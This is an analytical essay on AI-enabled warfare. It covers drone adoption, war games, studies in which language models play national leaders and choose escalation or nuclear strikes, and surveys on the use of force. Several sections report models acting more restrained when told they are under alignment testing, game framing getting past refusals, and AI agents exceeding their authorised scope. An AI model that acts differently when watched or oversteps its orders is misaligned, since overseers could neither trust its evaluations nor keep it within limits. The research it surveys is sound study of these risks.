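The American defence analyst Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups "punch above their weight". Hamas did this on 7 October, when it used commercial drones to drop explosives on the cameras and remote-controlled machine guns along Israel's border fence. Israel had far better sensors, but a few drones helped to disable them.

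Earlier groups had less success with drones. Calcara and colleagues found that drones used by Islamic State and Syrian rebels did limited damage, and that these groups didn't turn to drones when they were close to collapse. Syrian rebels did better in late 2024, when they used home-made attack drones in the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks. Drones were probably not the main cause, because his army was already weak and his allies were busy elsewhere.

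The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have had more strategic effect. From November 2023, they attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles, and many shipping companies began sending vessels around Africa. Like Iran in the Strait of Hormuz, they did this without advanced AI.

### Why owning advanced AI isn't enough

The United States has many of the world's best AI models but far fewer drones in combat than Ukraine. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, studied why and found eight bottlenecks:

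| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Technology | Small drones can't carry the computers that the best models need |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, though some units had left the drones at home when they deployed |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
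| Industry | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times as much to build in the United States, where weapons makers can't freely use Chinese parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout robot helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI update during fighting with the Houthis because he didn't know how it would perform |
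| Oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war |

A better AI model would help mainly with the first of these. Most of the others concern people, factories and rules. This is why American forces quickly adopted Maven, which runs on computers at headquarters, but have struggled to field autonomous drones.

War removes some of these obstacles. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The United States took its copy of the Shahed from contract to combat in less than a year, using a manufacturer that may have had only 15 employees. But Steckler warns that factories, supply chains and new training take time to set up, so an army that waits for a major war may adapt too late.

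Some delays are also worth keeping, because pilots who wait for permission to fire may avoid killing civilians, and testing can find faults before soldiers depend on a weapon. In 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. Steckler doesn't measure how long each bottleneck delays the military, and many of his examples come from army aviation, where he served. His study is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting when the United States will have an AI army.

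Ukraine's experience already matters more than American money in some areas. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone flown by a human pilot won the first phase of a Pentagon competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up.

### China's factories and robot training

China's manufacturing lead over the United States extends to drones and humanoid robots. Steckler says Chinese companies supply over 80% of the world's commercial drones and 90% of those sold in the United States. According to Vision of Humanity, they had close to 90% of the humanoid robot market in 2025. Two of them, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500.

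China is training those robots for combat in dedicated centres, but they are not yet soldiers, and the training doesn't show how well they would fight. Vision of Humanity also cites a Stanford finding that AI-powered robots still fail at nine out of ten everyday tasks. For now, the factories matter more than the humanoids, because the batteries, motors and sensors they make would also fit simpler military machines. China is also reportedly teaching its soldiers to fight an AI-equipped enemy by corrupting its data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms.

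China's control of drone parts gives it influence over wars it isn't fighting. Russia and Ukraine both depend on Chinese components, and many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. In a war between China and the United States, the Americans could lose access to these parts just when they needed to replace thousands of drones a day.

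## War games and simulated crises

In a war game, people play commanders or leaders and choose from a set of permitted moves, and an umpire or a rulebook determines what happens next. Some researchers now give these roles to language models. A game can include an army that nobody has built yet, but its designers have to decide how well the new weapons work. If the rules let a robot tank hit twice as often as a crewed one, the side with robot tanks will tend to win, and the result only reflects that assumption. Games are therefore better evidence of how people would use AI weapons than of who would win.

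### Robots as bait

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two games between American and Russian companies, units that usually have 100 to 200 soldiers. The RAND team adapted a commercial tabletop game to include robotic combat vehicles, some steered remotely by soldiers and others fully autonomous. Participants played one baseline game and one game with AI, under rules that allowed countermeasures such as jamming.

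The remote-controlled vehicles had weaknesses an enemy could easily exploit, while autonomous and crewed vehicles did better. Jamming in Ukraine supports this finding, although the game's designers had already assumed that jamming works. Players used the robots as armed scouts and often as bait, presumably to make the enemy fire and reveal its position. The Russian company could still stay in place because there was too little surveillance and artillery to force it to move.

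Each kind of game was played only once, so luck or one clever player could explain any difference in outcome. Tarraf and colleagues present their games mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to work out what such vehicles should be able to do. The use of robots as bait is probably the most informative result, because it came from the players' own choices.

### Losing machines instead of people

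If commanders use robots as bait, the enemy will destroy many of them, and each loss could give a government a reason to retaliate. Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, studied this risk in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals a series of crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone tended to respond with less force than those who lost a crewed aircraft.

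A real crisis went the same way in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes but called them off shortly before they were due. He said they might have killed 150 people, which would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have had more trouble explaining why he called off the strikes if a pilot had died.

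Governments sometimes hold back even after losing people rather than machines. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American surveillance plane and killed all 31 people on board. President Nixon considered air strikes but ordered none. Losing a machine makes restraint easier, but other considerations, such as the risk of a larger war, may matter more.

Because losing a drone matters less than losing a pilot, drones could also make incidents more common. A government may send a drone where it would never send a pilot, and its enemy may be readier to shoot the drone down. Suppose crewed patrols lead to ten incidents a year, each with a 3% chance of starting a war, and drone patrols lead to 30 incidents a year, each with a 1% chance. The yearly risk of war is about 26% in both cases. Lin-Greenberg's games measure only the response to an incident, so they can't show whether more frequent incidents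 would outweigh the lower risk from each one.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes another RAND war game, about a confrontation in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies. It concludes that uncrewed forces may also have the drawback of deterring an enemy less than crewed ones. A government shows that it cares about the outcome by putting its soldiers in danger, which it doesn't do if it sends machines that cost only money to replace.

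If only one side replaced its soldiers with machines, its leaders could absorb losses calmly, but the other side's leaders would still have dead soldiers to avenge. The side without AI might also decide that destroying machines puts too little pressure on its opponent, and attack bases, cities or shipping instead.

### Escalation at machine speed

In a war game run by Wong and colleagues, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. This signal is risky because an enemy can't see a software setting the way it can see a ship leave port.

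Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, he compared it to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other so quickly that prices collapse before anyone can intervene. During the American flash crash of 6 May 2010, a major share index fell about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades.

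Nobody can pause a war the way a stock exchange pauses trading, and deaths can't be reversed. Suppose two sides take turns retaliating, ten times in all and a little harder each time. If each decision takes a government six hours, the two sides have 60 hours to telephone each other. If machines respond in 30 seconds, the whole sequence takes five minutes. Scharre thinks competition could push armies to let machines respond even if their officers want to keep control, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. He expects this change to take decades.

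*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways existing technology could start such a sequence. Autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles from two countries might react to each other in ways neither government intended, or a program might automatically respond to a cyber attack.

Physical weapons limit the pace of fighting to some extent. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, and an empty launcher needs reloading. Cyber weapons have no such limit, and Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyber warfare. Militaries have had automatic air defences since the 1980s without a flash war, but they have rarely used the automatic modes in combat. Patriot batteries killed aircrew when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but these incidents gave no enemy a reason to retaliate.

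A flash war also requires both sides to act fast. If only one side has an AI army, the other responds at human speed, which gives the first side's leaders some time to stop between rounds. The weaker side faces a different danger, because its government might want to offer terms after the first hour but lose contact with its forces before agreeing on them. If it has nuclear weapons, fear of such an attack could also tempt it to delegate the decision to launch.

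No one has properly tested any of this. In a tabletop game, people take turns and discuss their moves, so they can talk about machine speed but don't experience it. One RAND game in which speed caused trouble shows that skilled players found the danger plausible, but it is little evidence of how often the danger would occur.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run a game with language models hundreds of times at low cost. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for fictional countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyber attacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead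 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated significantly at first, sometimes suddenly. Most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful ones were still more common.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the scenario. This is one of the few studies that directly compare models with human players. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

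In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play longer crises between two nuclear powers. One country had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

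The models played 21 games, three of them against copies of themselves. The wins in the table exclude those three.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher | All-out nuclear attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2, both by accident |
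| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1, by choice |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It usually stayed below the nuclear threshold in games without a deadline, while its opponents took territory, but it crossed the threshold in every game that had one. Nuclear threats usually failed for all three models. After one side took a nuclear action, which could be as mild as a warning, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

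Under the game's rules, whenever a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side responsible knew it was a mistake. At 10% per action, a game with 20 nuclear actions would have an 88% chance of at least one accident, and 86% of the games had one. GPT-5.2 never chose an all-out attack, but it twice came close enough for an accident to cause one.

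### How often models choose nuclear weapons

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure may be too high, because he counts every choice from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats to destroy cities. A game would therefore count even if a model made such a threat without firing anything.

No exact replication has appeared, but a much larger study examines a similar question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and varied them by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger. It posed each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8–22% of answers.

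The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, about 47% of games that long would include nuclear use. The remaining difference could come from the models, from opponents provoking each other over many turns, or from Payne's rules.

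The models' answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked such a model the same question could therefore get very different advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows how consistent experts would be.

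### How rules and prompts shape the result

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this alarming, but the models had little reason to concede under his scoring. In 1962, John F. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, the kind of step that would have counted as a loss in Payne's game.

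The prompts also pushed towards escalation. In one scenario, each side read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose its all-out attack in that scenario, on the fourth turn. All three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain everything. But the rules do make it risky to treat Payne's percentages as forecasts of a real crisis.

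Knowing when a game will end can encourage attacks, even if the game is very simple. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Each side did best by attacking while the other did nothing, but both did better under peace than if they attacked each other. War broke out in 65% of games when the models weren't told how long the game would last, and in all of them when they were told it had ten rounds. An attack in the last round can't be punished later, so each side can expect one. That leaves no reason to wait in the ninth round, or in any round before it.

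Letting the models exchange public messages cut the share of wars to 42.5%, although the messages weren't binding. Adding a third player raised it to about 81%. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each kind, enough to make these large differences convincing for the four models he tested. He doesn't claim that states would behave the same way. The models had only two possible actions, so they couldn't put troops on alert or offer a trade.

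*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with one that couldn't retaliate. The prompt presented the crisis as an academic game, told the model that the country's leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians. A launch guaranteed victory. Even when the country was already winning without a launch, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in all 30 of their English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but it did in 90% of runs when its side was losing.

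Small changes in wording had large effects. When Claude Sonnet's side was winning, it launched a nuclear strike in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs. Telling it to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93%. Several models refused when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a game. A safety test that uses only direct questions could therefore miss how a model behaves inside military planning software.

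### Whether AI forces would stay within orders

In 2026, agents built by leading AI laboratories acted outside their authorised scope, so developers can't assume that a capable system will keep to the limits they set. An army depends on such limits. Its forces may have orders to stay on one side of a border, spare a hospital or stop firing at noon. An enemy considering surrender also has to believe that surrendering will stop the attacks.

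Rare failures add up in a large force. If each of 10,000 drones has a one-in-10,000 chance of crossing a border on a given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Human soldiers disobey orders too, but usually a few at a time, whereas 10,000 drones with the same software might all make the same mistake at once.

Testing can find some of these faults, but a model may behave differently when the prompt says it is a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21, but it fell to 7 when the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 models became less willing. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the models without that sentence, but when it was added, civilian casualties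 mattered most for 12.

This means that an army could approve a model for its restraint in tests and get something more aggressive in the field. The result doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that it does. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline creates the same problem, because a test without a deadline would have made it look very cautious.

An army could add limits that don't rely on the model's judgement. For example, a drone could carry too little fuel to reach the border, or need a new code every hour to keep its weapons active. Such limits also make the drone less useful. If the enemy jams the code signal, the drone stops fighting, so commanders would be tempted to remove that safeguard during a hard battle.

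### Which games gave only one side an AI army

The company-level game by Tarraf and colleagues comes closest of all these games to a battle between a side with AI and a side without it. The robots were presumably American, since "robotic combat vehicle" is the US Army's name for a type of vehicle it was developing. But the game covered only one small engagement between two modern armies.

The sides in the other games differed in other ways or not at all. Wong and colleagues gave autonomous systems to both sides. Lin-Greenberg varied which kind of aircraft a side lost, and Lamparth compared models with people in the same crisis. Payne's two countries had different numbers of warheads and divisions, but language models led both. Touchent's scenario was the most one-sided, because only one country had nuclear weapons. The results suggest that some models would advise a much stronger side to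 use its advantage even when it didn't need to. But the advantage was nuclear weapons, not an AI army, and the opponent's moves were fixed in advance.

A better test would repeat the same crisis with an AI army on neither side, on one side or on both, using new players each time. It would need many games, because if a side won 14 of 20 with AI and 10 of 20 without it, the difference could easily be luck.

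## Surveys and interviews on the use of machine forces

A government that sends machines to war instead of soldiers doesn't have to explain soldiers' deaths to voters, so it may be more willing to fight. This casualty argument applies only to the AI-equipped side, because its enemy's soldiers still die. Researchers have tested parts of the argument with survey experiments that vary the weapon used in a hypothetical attack and compare people's responses.

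### Why fewer casualties might mean more wars

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) explains the argument in terms of bargaining. Nuclear weapons may have prevented wars by greatly increasing the losses each side would expect, whereas drones reduce the expected losses of the side that has them. In the earlier example, two states claim a territory worth 100. The stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and both prefer any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 to war. If an AI army cuts the stronger side's loss to 2, it won't accept less than 58. Peace is still possible, but the weaker side gets a worse deal and fewer deals are acceptable to both.

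Mistakes are more dangerous when there are fewer possible deals. Suppose the weaker side wrongly thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, so it demands at least 45. The two sides' minimum demands add up to 95 before the AI army, so they can still agree, but to 103 with it, so they fight.

Critics of drones worry most about their use by democracies. The American writer Peter Singer argues that politicians treat war less seriously when they can avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter". Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whom Walsh and Schulzke also cite, expect drones to make small wars easier but major wars less likely, because drones can keep conflicts from escalating.

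Other writers think fear of casualties has made American threats less believable. In a 1996 confrontation over Taiwan, a Chinese official reportedly told the Americans, "you don't have the will". If machines removed doubts about American will, some enemies might give way without a fight.

Both views assume that casualties strongly affect public support, but researchers disagree about this. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped sharply after the first losses and more slowly later. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that Americans care more about whether a war will succeed than about casualties.

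### Drones and paratroopers in Yemen

Walsh and Schulzke gave Americans an invented news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each person read one of three versions, in which the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Participants then rated the plan on a seven-point scale, from definitely not attacking to definitely attacking. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment twice, once with 1,000 adults chosen to represent the US population and once with 1,202 recruited through an online job site.

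People who read about paratroopers were less keen on the attack than people who read about drones. In the representative sample, their odds of giving it the highest rating were 28% lower. Walsh and Schulzke call them 28% "less likely" to do so, which overstates the difference. If half the drone readers chose the highest rating, about 42% of the paratrooper readers would. The effect was somewhat larger in the online sample. Walsh and Schulzke call the effect on overall support small and doubt that it would decide whether the country went to war.

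The effect disappeared when the alternative to drones was crewed aircraft. In the story, the militants were believed to have no weapons that could hit the planes, so readers had little reason to fear for the pilots. Machines may therefore raise public support mainly when they replace infantry, or aircraft that the enemy can shoot down. Most military drones in 2026 can't do an infantry soldier's job, so this part of the casualty argument applies mostly to future machines.

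Readers expected more American casualties when paratroopers were sent, but their estimates of success and civilian deaths barely changed with the type of force. This suggests that support differed because readers were concerned for American soldiers. The drone and aircraft stories mentioned the risk to Americans, which could have produced the result, but an earlier experiment without those details found a similar preference for drones over ground troops.

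That earlier experiment also varied the purpose of the attack. Respondents supported counterterrorism more than humanitarian missions or attacks on foreign states, and their support fell as civilian deaths became more likely. A state whose machines killed more civilians might therefore lose some of the support it gained by protecting its own soldiers.

McDonald and Walsh (2020) argue that such experiments may overstate the effect of drones, because leaders may choose drones for wars that would be especially dangerous for ground troops. Respondents who are told that the government is sending drones may therefore imagine a different war. McDonald and Walsh repeated the design in three experiments that controlled what respondents believed about why the government had chosen the weapon.

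### Public views of autonomous weapons

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, asked 1,000 Americans in 2013 about weapons that would choose their own targets, which the drones in the Yemen story weren't described as doing. Her openDemocracy article *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55% were opposed, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed, if both figures are shares of the whole sample. Most of the military personnel she surveyed were also opposed.

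Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, used a version of her question but gave some people more context. People were more likely to support autonomous weapons if they heard that the weapons would protect American forces, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report on a lecture he gave, published in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News.

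Carpenter (2016) criticised this approach in *How not to measure the public conscience*. Her objection matters in a debate about banning the weapons, where the question is what people find morally acceptable. But the answers people give after hearing the case for the weapons are probably more useful for predicting whether a public would support a war, because a government that wanted to use the weapons would certainly say that they saved soldiers' lives.

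Opposition also depends on how well people think autonomous weapons work. *Algorithmic Aversion*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes varied significantly with whether people thought these weapons made more errors than weapons with human operators. Support could therefore fall after one widely reported accident or rise with a good safety record.

Nearly all of these experiments used American respondents. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran theirs in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Information about the risk of attacking the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China, though some people there may be reluctant to criticise weapons in a survey.

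### How experts and cadets respond to AI

Voters rarely decide what to do in a crisis, so the views of officials and officers may matter more. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two experiments with American national security experts, who were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This is evidence against the idea that AI makes leaders readier to fight, at least when they know that AI did the analysis.

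The experts also thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI weapon accidentally killed American troops than when a similar accident involved only human operators. So in an unequal war, the side with AI might react calmly to losing drones, as in Lin-Greenberg's war games, while the side without it might be especially angry about people killed by machines. But this assumes that officials elsewhere react as Americans do. The experiments also date from 2022 or earlier, before most officials had used a chatbot.

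Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested whether 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, trusted AI too much. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university.

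| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |
| Agreed that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagreed | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, Kahn and colleagues still estimated that a cadet would follow wrong advice from the AI 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a member of the public. Adjusting for practice scores matters because the public scored barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to accept advice.

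They suggest that military training may explain this, but they can't prove it because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the two groups also differed in nationality. The cadets did respond to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when told that it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference.

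The high rate of rejected advice may be a bigger problem for an AI army than blind trust, because good software is of little use if officers ignore it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew didn't believe it. In the experiment, though, some cadets may have rejected correct advice because they were confident in their own answer, not because they distrusted AI.

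The cadets are also years away from command, and their mistakes in the test could not get anyone killed. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with experienced officers. They cite earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how armies should use and supervise it.

### What senior officials expect

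Interviews can reach people who have helped make decisions about war. Experts consulted for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), warned that AI could lower the political costs of war and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. These experts know how governments work, and their warning matches the casualty argument.

The paper is weak evidence that the argument is correct. It doesn't describe how the team conducted the interviews or how many people gave this warning. It names 18 people who spoke with the team, all at American institutions, and one of them is OpenAI's own chief economist. Another is Michael Horowitz, so his interview isn't fully independent of his own experiments. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject because it sells AI, and the paper recommends closer cooperation between governments and companies like OpenAI.

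None of the interviewees was confident they could predict how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. He thought AI's effect on armed forces would depend more on their ability to absorb the technology than on the technology itself.

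RAND Europe reached a similar conclusion in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a short study for Britain's defence and foreign ministries. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) list deep uncertainty about AI's effects among their most important findings. They offer a first ranking of the issues but say it should change as the evidence improves. The ministries wanted an initial overview to guide further work, so the study is more useful as a list of possible dangers than as a forecast.

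### From survey answers to decisions about war

Machines could have a large effect on governments' decisions even though the effect in the Yemen experiment was small. Several researchers whom Walsh and Schulzke cite think American leaders overestimate how much the public minds casualties. A president who wrongly expects voters to turn against a war after 20 deaths might refuse to send soldiers but agree to send robots. A survey of voters would not show this effect, because it depends on what the president believes about voters.

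Leaders can also start wars without majority support, and they influence what the public thinks. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argues that views on a war's prospects depend heavily on party loyalty and on what politicians say. Experiments leave out the political debate, since everyone reads the same short story and no opposition leader calls the attack a disaster.

The surveys provide the weakest evidence about long wars. They measure support for an attack before it happens, when nobody has died. If casualties wear down support over several years, replacing soldiers with machines might matter most years into a war, because a public that had lost no one might have little reason to demand withdrawal. Researchers would have to follow the same people through a real war to test this.

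Voters also notice harms other than casualties. Expensive oil probably contributed to American opposition to the 2026 war on Iran. An enemy that can't kill many of the other side's soldiers may still be able to raise the price of fuel.

Very little of this research covers people who might have to face an AI army without having one themselves. Of the four countries that Rosendorf and colleagues studied, Brazil comes closest, but the study asked whether people supported using autonomous weapons, not how they would respond to being attacked by them. Kahn and colleagues drew their public sample from the United States, China, Russia and six other rich countries. *AI on the Battlefield*, a newer survey of 2,500 people, covered only the United States.

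Evidence from places where drones have attacked is mostly indirect. David Kilcullen, an Australian who advised the US military on fighting insurgents, and Andrew Exum, a US Army veteran, have argued that drone strikes create a "siege mentality" and turn civilians against the United States. The political scientist Aqil Shah, who interviewed people from Pakistan's tribal areas, found little evidence that the strikes there increased militant recruitment. Those strikes were occasional attacks on militants, not an invasion by machines. There is little survey evidence on whether a population would surrender sooner to an army it couldn't hurt, or would fight longer because machines were killing its people.
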